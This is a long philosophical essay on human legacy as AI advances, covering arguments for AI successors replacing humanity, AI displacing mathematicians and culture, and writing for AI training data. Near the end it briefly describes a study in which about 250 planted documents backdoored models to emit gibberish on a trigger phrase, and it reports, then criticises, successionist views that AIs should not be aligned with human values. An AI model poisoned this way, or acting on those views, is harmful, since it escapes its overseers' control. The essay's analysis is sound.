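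These replies seem correct. Having more than 550 children did little for the meaning of the sperm donor's life. Hanson could say that he is only reporting a habit of evolved creatures. If so, the habit evolved in animals whose offspring were also animals, and it may not extend to software. It also wouldn't give anyone a reason to indulge an AI, just as the evolution of jealous rage doesn't give anyone a reason to act on it.

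Hanson prefers descendants that do less harm to our other descendants, even though one that wiped out all the others might spread very successfully. This standard comes from a judgment about which descendants are good, not from the theory of selection. A descendant can also be a rival. King Lear gave his kingdom to his two elder daughters, and they shut him out in a storm.

### Four possible heirs

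To see what the teacher would need from an heir, suppose four possible heirs outlast her. The first is her daughter, and the second is the former pupil who now teaches chemistry himself. The third is a grandson who despises the town and burns the notes he inherits for the second edition of her book. The fourth is a computer archive that holds her book and recordings of all her lessons but experiences nothing.

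| | How it comes from her | Resemblance to her | Conscious? | Cares about what she handed down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Daughter** | Birth and upbringing | Strong in some ways | Yes | Partly |
| **Pupil** | Teaching | A few habits and explanations | Yes | Yes, about chemistry |
| **Hostile grandson** | Birth and family life | Her temper and a quarter of her DNA | Yes | No |
| **Archive** | Copying | Her exact words | No | No |

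The grandson carries on her genetic legacy but ends part of her cultural legacy. He comes from her, resembles her and is conscious, but those three features together don't make him the heir she hoped for. The pupil has none of her DNA and resembles her much less, but he is a far better heir to her chemistry because he wants children to understand it.

Someone can care about an inheritance and still change it. If the pupil later found that her book gave the wrong founding date for the oldest mill, he would serve the book better by correcting the date than by repeating it. An artificial successor could likewise reject much of what we believe and still be a good heir, if it understood why we had cared about the questions and had reasons for its own answers.

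The archive preserves more of her than anything else does. If people or conscious machines return to it after a thousand years, it will have greatly helped her legacy. If nobody ever does, her book will be much like the novel that burned before anyone could read it, except that people read hers while the town lasted.

The case is harder if the system isn't conscious but behaves as if it cared. It repairs the archive, corrects the dates and teaches chemistry to other machines, which teach it to more machines. Someone who thinks a contribution consists only of its effects might say the teacher's legacy was thriving, since the chemistry would go on having effects indefinitely. But nobody would be curious about why salt dissolves, or pleased to find out. On Martela's account, meaning comes from doing good beyond oneself. The machines' lessons would then add little to the meaning of the teacher's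 life, because it's hard to see whom they would benefit.

An artificial heir worth having would therefore resemble the pupil more than the daughter. It would have learned from us, be conscious, and care about at least some of what it had learned. AI systems trained on human writing already meet the first condition, but that tells us little about whether they are conscious or care about what they have learned. The grandson, for example, had heard all his grandmother's stories without coming to care about them.

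### Whether replacement would be a loss even with worthy heirs

If our successors met all three conditions and also lived better lives than ours, Shiller thinks it would be good for humanity to make way for them. He assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant feature that natural minds have, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our cruelty, self-defeating desires and decline in old age. Because land, energy and materials are limited, he concludes that if artificial beings could use them to live much better lives than humans can, we should arrange our own extinction so that those resources go to them.

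Under Shiller's proposal, nobody would have to die early. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the last, or a final generation raising artificial children who would keep it company in old age. He opposes forcing this on anyone and leaves open whether people would have a duty to do it or it would merely be good and decent.

Shiller's main moral premise is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. He defends this by comparing it to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving later generations a much worse planet, even though different people would be born if we acted differently. Shiller sees no good way to accept this while denying that we should also make the future better. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't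 make particular future people better or worse off. We can only choose between populations with higher and lower levels of well-being, and choosing the lower level seems equally wrong whether we describe it as making the future worse or as failing to make it better.

He also answers people who would miss our imperfections. If struggle and failure make a life richer, we could give artificial beings the most beneficial amount of both, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. Medicine might improve human beings instead, but our bodies weren't built for easy repair and would still need a lot of food and space. If we value variety, artificial beings could be much more varied than people, and a few small human communities could remain.

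In *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams denied that human beings need to pass this kind of test. He thought the universe has no point of view from which humans are important or unimportant, but that we are, unsurprisingly, important to ourselves. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we try to rescue them because they are human, without first checking how rational or self-aware they are.

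Critics compare this attitude to racism, but Williams thought it works differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they couldn't just say that someone was black, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" needs no such support. The targets of racism can also answer back, whereas no other animal on earth can ask us to justify how we treat it.

Williams then imagined benevolent aliens who arrive with much more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They find that human cultures cause instability, and offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. Finally, he supposed that these wise and fair aliens conclude that things will never improve in our part of the universe until we are gone. Someone who thinks that moral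 principles must be acceptable from every point of view might have to agree with them. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?"

His question has less force against Shiller than against the aliens, who would presumably have to kill people or stop them having children. If everyone freely chose to have fewer children and the last people died in comfort, nobody would be on the losing side. Loyalty normally means protecting people who exist or will exist, and Shiller's plan takes nothing from them. Julian Savulescu also objected that species membership is arbitrary, according to the abstract of *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), which defends Williams. Shiller similarly regards our attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex.

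But loyalty can be reasonable even when it doesn't depend on merit. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who says what determines value must accept that replacing humans might turn out to be best. That follows only if we should always exchange a valuable thing for one with more of the same value. A father can say exactly what he loves about his daughter, such as her curiosity and her jokes, without being willing to exchange her for a more curious and funnier child. Like the daughter, humanity already exists, even if its future members don't. Someone who shares Cohen's bias in favour of existing value, or agrees with Frick that humanity has final value, has a reason to keep humanity going even if its successors would be happier.

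Shiller's premise is also less secure than he suggests. He says someone who accepts his other assumptions could still deny that we owe much to future generations, but he considers this an extreme view. A more moderate view would be that we owe later people good lives, with a safe climate and enough to eat, but not the best lives any possible being could have. On that view, ruining the planet would be wrong, but having ordinary human grandchildren would not. Finneron-Burns would add that the artificial beings we never made could not complain.

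Shiller admits that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. In a footnote, he says a stronger conclusion is about as plausible as his own, namely that we should also eliminate all animal life on earth and use the resources for artificial creatures. Reading this might make readers more inclined to reject an assumption.

People can want successors without wanting to be replaced. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them from extinction. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to its end, they add, it might be useful to have a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. Similarly, a woman can be glad she has made a good will without wanting to die soon. On this view, replacement would still be a serious loss, but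 a much smaller one than extinction with no successor.

### The dispute over AI succession

Most public arguments about AI and extinction take for granted that extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises in what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI risk. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what. Yann LeCun, an optimist about AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. In the dispute over artificial successors, people disagree about whether it is unacceptable.

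Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, is among the best-known defenders of succession. He argued to Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that it is inevitable because no authority speaks for all of humanity, researchers will discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will eventually acquire most of the power. In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says we should therefore embrace it with courage and pride. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

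Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to embrace it, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to be proud of it or bring it forward. Sutton gives a better reason in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, where he describes AI as "the natural continuation of what humans are", because it grows out of our desire to understand the world and to make tools. That makes AI a human achievement, but nuclear weapons grew out of the same desires. Whether AI would also be a worthy heir depends on what it cares about.

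Daniel Faggella, the founder of Emerj, puts conditions on succession. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes his idea of a "worthy successor", which would be more capable and intelligent than people. According to the page for his episode with Sutton, he uses his interview series to ask what comes "after man" and how we should define and create such a successor. Another episode, with the cosmologist Martin Rees, is titled *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Requiring consciousness would rule out handing the world to an archive, but it wouldn't be enough on its own, since the grandson who burned the notes was also conscious.

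In *The Silicon Man* (2026), an essay in the magazine Arena, Ginevra Davis goes further and suggests that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life as a whole. She admits that having a purpose isn't enough to make life meaningful, and cites Nozick's example of people who learn that aliens bred them for food. But she thinks building superintelligence also has the cosmic scale people want from a meaning of life, and is personal because AI systems learn from what ordinary people have written. Her claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon" has the same weakness as the claim that people exist to pass on their genes, since evolution has no aims.

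Davis finds it hardest to show that the superintelligence would be good, and she argues for this with a kind of bet. If nothing really matters, we lose nothing by building it, and if something does, minds much greater than ours should be able to discover what it is. But she overlooks other possibilities. Things might matter because creatures like us care about them, as Williams thought, and then a mind that didn't share our concerns might never discover what matters. Or the superintelligence might understand perfectly well that a child is suffering and still not care, which is true of some intelligent people.

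In his posts, Elon Musk has repeated a forecast about superintelligence, but his attitude to it has changed. According to Davis, Musk wrote in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In April 2025, Musk repeated the forecast without the regret. On 5 October 2026, he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

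Musk compared humanity to a bootloader for superintelligence in a post. The AI researcher Gary Marcus called this terrifying and thought Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk didn't say in the post that people should die out, and a bootloader usually stays on the computer after its work is done. But it has nothing left to do, and the comparison makes humanity's success depend on what happens to the superintelligence. Musk didn't say whether the superintelligence would be conscious or remember us.

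The statistician Olle Häggström and the journalist Sigal Samuel have written about people who welcome such a future. Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* contrasts them with people who want AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. In a passage that Torres quotes, Samuel defines AI successionists as people who regard AI as "our rightful heir". They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. But rejecting alignment undermines the comparison with an heir. If we deliberately avoid giving our successors any of our values, whether they care about anything we hand down will largely depend on luck.

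### Transformed humans

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues the label hides a second way for our species to end. AI successionists want to build new minds that take our place. Others want humans to transform themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers, until their descendants are no longer human. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Torres thinks this transformation would also lead to the extinction of our biological species, although many of its supporters reject AI successionism.

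The distinction matters for legacy even if both routes end with no biological humans. In a gradual transformation, each generation would know the one before it and could bring up the next. The teacher's great-granddaughter might spend her childhood in an ordinary body and her old age in a computer, but she would still have heard stories about the teacher from her grandmother. In a sudden handover to machines, many more people would be outlived only by strangers, which is what Scheffler thought made the future feel alien. Still, many small changes can add up to a large one, and transformed people might eventually care less about our projects than a robot like Data would.

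Biological humans might also live alongside their successors. Torres calls this the coexistence view and considers it totally implausible, because people would be of no use to posthumans and would consume resources the posthumans wanted. This fear is reasonable if the successors are hostile or indifferent, but successors that cared about what they had inherited might also care about the people they inherited it from, just as many people look after elderly parents who can do nothing for them in return. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the human species should die out, so the charge against Amodei rests on what Torres expects to happen once posthumans exist. According to Torres, many others say explicitly that posthumans should take our place, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that there may be ethical reasons not to keep us around.

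Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence or any other digital posthumans. Surveys in the United States suggest strong but not unanimous opposition. In a nationally representative survey from 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that 63% of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

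Neither result shows what people think about succession, because someone might oppose dangerous machines but welcome kind ones that loved our music. Anthis and colleagues also asked about banning AI that could feel, and support was slightly higher, at 69%. Those supporters wanted to prohibit the capacity for feeling, which an artificial heir would need to enjoy anything we left it.

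## Legacy when people survive but AI displaces them

If people survive but AI displaces them, the chemistry teacher's descendants may be richer and healthier than she was, but they will get most of their lessons, songs and discoveries from machines. Mathematics is the clearest example so far. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems began proving theorems that some mathematicians had spent whole careers on.

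### When AI proves the theorem first

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

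These claims need checking. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, although Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the count at 127 problems, or 34%. A Lean proof establishes only the statement in the code, so someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians were asking about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a Cambridge team found a mismatch between the Lean code and the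 written paper for OpenAI's earlier proof about the flow of fluids. The team still thought the code probably contained a correct solution.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof, 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

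The same afternoon, colleagues of Alessandro Masullo released his 940-page draft of a proof, which he had spent almost twelve years writing without AI. He is now in much the same position as the stranger whose proof would have appeared a week after the mathematician's, except that his rival used AI. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several readers, using AI, have found possible problems in the draft. But suppose he can repair them.

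Of the four parts of a contribution, Masullo's activity is untouched, because his twelve years of thought were as good as they would have been if Claude had never existed. He has lost the credit for being first. His work has less effect than it would have had, but it still has some. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, says in a news report carried by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* that Masullo's approach is completely different from Alpöge's. It also aims at a more general hypothesis. By Rosenthal's standard Masullo isn't replaceable, because mathematicians could learn things from his proof that they couldn't learn from the other proof.

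A human proof may have the advantage in how mathematicians receive it. Experts believe Alpöge's proof, but nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands its steps. The mathematician Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that mathematics is about the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer. Heegner's paper, by contrast, had few readers because experts doubted it.

This leaves work for people to do. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. Mathematicians have given most of the prestige to the first stage because proofs were scarce. Once AI makes proofs abundant, the later stages become the bottleneck, and Tao considers the last of them the most valuable. The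 history of algebra gives his view some support. In the 1820s, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that his proof is now largely forgotten, while the framework Évariste Galois developed soon afterwards transformed algebra.

AI may learn to do these stages too. Tao expects its explanations to get much better, though he warns that a proof can be too polished to learn from, because awkward passages show readers where the author struggled. He thinks acceptance will remain a slow, human process. But if an AI could write the best textbook on every subject, mathematicians would mostly be readers. They would still have to understand each theorem for themselves, but understanding leaves less behind than any other part of mathematics.

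Displacement by AI is hardest on people in the middle of a project. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI's release wiped out the research programmes of many early-career researchers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Someone four years into a doctorate can't get those years back, while a student starting next year can still choose a topic with AI in mind.

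### Lederman on being first

Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, compares researchers with polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had been there a month earlier. People can discover a territory only once, so discoveries are a scarce resource that AI could use up. If discovery is valuable in itself, later generations would lose one of the best kinds of human life.

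Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas, admits that part of him would like this argument to be right, but he rejects it. He argues that if aliens turned out to have discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because his discovery still relieved a great deal of suffering on earth. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

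The example works only because the aliens kept their penicillin to themselves. If they had supplied it to every hospital in 1900, Fleming's discovery in 1928 would have saved nobody. AI companies sell and publish what their systems find, so they are more like aliens who share. Lederman may be right that coming first has no value of its own, but on a single planet a person usually has to come first, or at least early, to have much effect.

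He addresses part of this problem when he discusses service, meaning work that meets other people's needs. He thinks service is good in itself for the person who does it, and that its disappearance would be a real loss but wouldn't make the world worse overall. Many people hate their jobs, and he thinks it is a kind of narcissism to regret the end of disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero.

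Lederman also expects to lose the feeling of being part of a shared human project. He calls his own field a little backwater, but he can follow enough physics and mathematics to feel that he is on the same team as the people who do them. He fears that a superintelligence's work would mean as little to him as ours does to a cockroach. This loss matters more for legacy than losing priority does. The old choir member could feel that she was looking after the music for later singers because she could imagine what they would hear in it. If the best music of the next century were beyond human hearing or understanding, she would have no such connection with it.

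Lederman finds the closest comparison in the dying dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his wife grew up. They have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts and names for every hundred yards of the walk up to the summer pastures. The young people drive up now, and some buy their chestnuts in shops. Few of the old people would go back to not being sure of a meal, yet he thinks they are right to grieve. Like the Crow, they have outlived practices that gave their actions meaning, though they mostly chose to give theirs up for something better.

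Lederman thinks many things could replace needed work. People would have family and friends, wonderful art, and what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, which are voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles, such as climbing a mountain that a helicopter could reach. They could work on their own characters. They could also learn what AI had discovered, since understanding something may be good even for someone who wasn't the first to understand it. Most of these pursuits end when the person who enjoys them dies. The future Lederman describes could therefore be full of meaning with much less legacy, but only if meaning can also come from things other than legacy.

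### The achievement gap

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that whether something counts as a person's achievement depends on how valuable the result is, how far her own actions produced it, and how much effort or skill it took. Automation can improve the result while reducing her part in it, a problem that Lederman's emphasis on consequences tends to hide. They compare the resulting "achievement gap", in which something good happens and nobody seems to deserve the praise, to the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

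If an AI tutor does the teaching for the young woman who inherits the teacher's classroom, her pupils may learn more chemistry than the teacher's did, but she will have done little except hand out laptops. By Lederman's test, nothing important has gone wrong, because the pupils understand why salt dissolves. Danaher and Nyholm would say she has lost one of the things that made the job meaningful.

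Alpöge's case is less clear. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge had played a central part in choosing which ideas to explore, and compared him to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. A jockey still gets credit for a win, so the gap between a result and a person's achievement can be partial. That gap looks much wider for most of the results in OpenAI's October release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that the company used one fixed procedure for most of them, with about three hours of computing each. The engineers who built the model and the mathematicians whose writing it learned from all achieved something, but it is hard to say whose achievement any particular theorem is.

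Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, observes that names like Noether's theorem and Hilbert space give credit by tying results that anyone could reproduce to a particular person and style of thought. A theorem from an AI may have a sound proof but lack that human history.

An achievement gap is a loss to the worker, but it must be weighed against the interests of the people she works for. No patient should get a worse operation so that the surgeon can feel proud of it. There is much less reason to hand work over to AI when little is at stake for anyone else, as in writing a local history.

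### How culture could stop depending on people

Culture as a whole might stop depending on people, which would be a far greater loss than one worker's. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. People produce new variants of songs, tools and ideas, pass them on, and select some to keep. Machines now take part in all three processes.

Machines add new variants to culture, as they have in the game of Go. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, human professionals began to play better and more original moves, as Minkyu Shin and colleagues found in a 2023 study of 5.8 million moves going back to 1950. Chatbots also pass things on, because people copy them. Hiromu Yakura, Brinkmann and others found in recordings of academic talks that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", more often after its release.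 Recommendation algorithms already select many of the songs and articles that people come across.

None of this has to be bad for anyone, and the Go players gained from it. But in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues explain how it could go wrong without any AI system seizing power. They note that culture has always needed human minds to make, carry and enjoy it, and that this dependence has kept it roughly in line with what people need. They think several developments could weaken the dependence.

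The simplest form of displacement is substitution. AI can produce stories, pictures and music more cheaply than people can, and fit them to each person's taste. Readers, publishers and advertisers who choose an AI's novel are each making a reasonable choice, but human novelists may lose their audience as a result, even though nobody decided that they should.

AI can also substitute for human company. People pick up much of their culture from friends, teachers and partners. An AI companion is available at any hour and keeps responding for as long as someone wants to talk. As people spend more time with AI companions, they rely less on each other for conversation and an audience.

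A third development is that AI could weaken the selection against harmful ideas. In the past, a way of life that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, once had several thousand members in the United States and now have only a few. If AI systems can create, spread and store ideas among themselves, an idea could flourish even if it was bad for every human who held it. It could also spread much faster than before, while people would still need years to notice the harm and build up resistance, as they did with cigarette advertising.

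Finally, culture affects the economy and the state, and they affect culture. If companies need fewer workers and governments depend less on taxing wages, both have less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. If AI has also shaped the culture, handing over still more to AI might then seem natural.

Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and don't claim to have measured how far AI has already displaced people. Their point about selection is the most original and the least certain. As long as companies build AI systems to please paying customers, human taste still decides which products survive. But people often click on things they wouldn't choose on reflection, so this connects culture only loosely to human interests.

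### How much new text and music comes from AI

Of these developments, AI replacing human work is the easiest to measure. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite used a commercial AI detector to classify 65,000 English-language web articles published between 2020 and May 2025. By late 2024, about half of new articles appeared to be written mainly by AI, and the share then levelled off.

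Graphite tested the detector on articles from before ChatGPT and on articles the firm had generated with AI. The detector wrongly attributed 4.2% of the first group to AI and missed 0.6% of the second. If p is the true share of AI articles, the detector should report 0.994p + 0.042(1 − p). A reported share of 50% then means a true share of about 48%, so errors of this size hardly matter. The sample is a bigger problem because it came from a public web archive that many newspapers block, so human writing may be more common than the figures suggest.

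Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) examined 186,000 articles published in summer 2025 by about 1,500 American newspapers and found that around 9% were partly or wholly AI-generated. They used a detector called Pangram, whose makers trained it on human texts paired with AI imitations so that it would pick up differences in style rather than subject. Such detectors can miss AI text that a person has edited heavily.

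The best figures for music come from the streaming service Deezer, which reported in January 2026 that it was receiving about 60,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 39% of everything uploaded. Its researchers have shown that the last step in common music generators, which turns compressed data back into sound, leaves regularly spaced peaks in the recording's frequencies. Software can detect these peaks, although listeners can't hear them. Altering the audio can sometimes hide them, and a new kind of generator might not produce them.

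AI's share of the culture being published has grown much faster than its share of the audience, and a songwriter can lose far more to one popular rival than to a million tracks that nobody plays. In November 2025, Deezer said AI tracks made up only about 0.5% of streams, and that most of those streams were fraudulent, coming from bots that play songs to collect royalties. Graphite found that people had written 86% of the articles that appeared in Google's results.

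These figures leave out private conversations, where teachers may have more to lose. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) counted about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025 and classed about a tenth as requests for tutoring or teaching. Some of the people making these requests would otherwise have asked a teacher or parent, but many would have asked nobody.

### Having children

People are having fewer children, which weakens the assumption that displacement by AI would leave genetic legacy intact. The United Nations put the world's fertility rate at about 2.2 children per woman in 2024, down from around five in the 1960s. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. The rate in the United States was just under 1.6 in 2024. South Korea, which has had one of the lowest rates in the world, fell to 0.72 in 2023 and rose to about 0.80 in 2025.

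When people have m children on average, Chang's equation for family lines becomes q = e^(m(q − 1)), where q is the chance that a line dies out. That chance rises from 20% at two children each to about 36% at the American rate of 1.6. At 0.8 children each, every line eventually ends because the whole population is disappearing.

Modern AI can't have started this decline in fertility. American fertility first fell below replacement in the early 1970s and South Korea's in the 1980s, while ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. South Korea's small recovery came as chatbots were spreading, though weddings postponed during the pandemic probably explain much of it.

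AI could still make the decline worse if people chose artificial partners over human ones. In *Counterfeit Connections* (2025), Brian Willoughby and colleagues surveyed almost 3,000 American adults and found that 19% had chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. The share was 31% among men aged 18 to 30 and 23% among women of the same age. Trying a chatbot once doesn't mean someone has given up on marriage, and the survey can't show whether lonely people turn to AI partners or become lonely because of them.

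A four-week experiment by Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), with 981 participants, found that people who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't show that heavier use caused either outcome. No published study seems to have followed users of AI companions long enough to see whether they marry or have children less often.

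Lederman discusses Nick Bostrom's suggestion that loving parents would one day leave child-rearing to robots, which could teach children better and would never snap at them. Lederman isn't sure, because much of what parents do meets small needs, and the value of people meeting these needs for each other might outweigh doing it less well than robots. He could draw a better reply from Brighouse and Swift's account. If the good of raising a child lies in the relationship, a father who hands his child over to a robot loses that good, and so does the child.

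### Writing for AI systems

Some writers think AI offers a new way to leave a legacy. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that people who write online help decide what future AI systems, which learn from text, will be like. The economist Tyler Cowen said in early 2025 that he had written his latest book mostly for AIs, and he has argued that writing for them is most people's best chance at intellectual immortality. Even famous authors are usually forgotten, but an AI that has absorbed someone's work could tell her great-grandchildren roughly what she would have thought.

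During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts billions of numbers to make the prediction slightly better. The model doesn't keep a copy of the text. If the teacher's history of the mills has 100,000 words, it would make up about one 115-millionth of the 15 trillion word-pieces that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 models.

Models do memorise some books. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested how readily models reproduce short passages word for word. One model with 70 billion parameters had at least an even chance of reproducing passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter book, but it had memorised very little of most other books. People have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the internet, and repetition makes a model memorise text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models also answered factual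 questions better when more of their training documents covered the answer. So Cowen's great-grandchildren may get a fair impression of him, but the teacher's great-grandchildren would probably get a plausible invention unless the AI could look up her book.

As with medieval romances, survival depends on having many copies. But a little-known author may have the advantage of no competition. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in training data to make models produce gibberish whenever a certain rare phrase appeared. About 250 documents were enough for both a small model and one more than twenty times larger. The researchers were studying sabotage, but their result suggests that a few texts can clearly affect what a model says about a subject that nothing else in its training data covers. If the teacher's book is the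 only account of the mills, and enough websites repeat it, whatever an AI tells people about the mills may come from her.

Most of this is influence rather than reception. Her sentences have changed how a machine answers questions, much as Recorde's equals sign changed how people write sums, but users will rarely see her name. An AI can summarise her argument and praise her use of the wage records. Whether it understands them as a reader does, or appreciates anything, depends on unsettled questions about machine minds, which also make it hard to recognise a worthy artificial heir.

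When an AI looks up the teacher's book and sends a curious girl in the town to read it, the girl is the one who receives the work, and the AI has done the job of a good librarian. That is a modest hope, but the teacher can make it more likely by putting the book online, making it free to copy, and getting the dates right.
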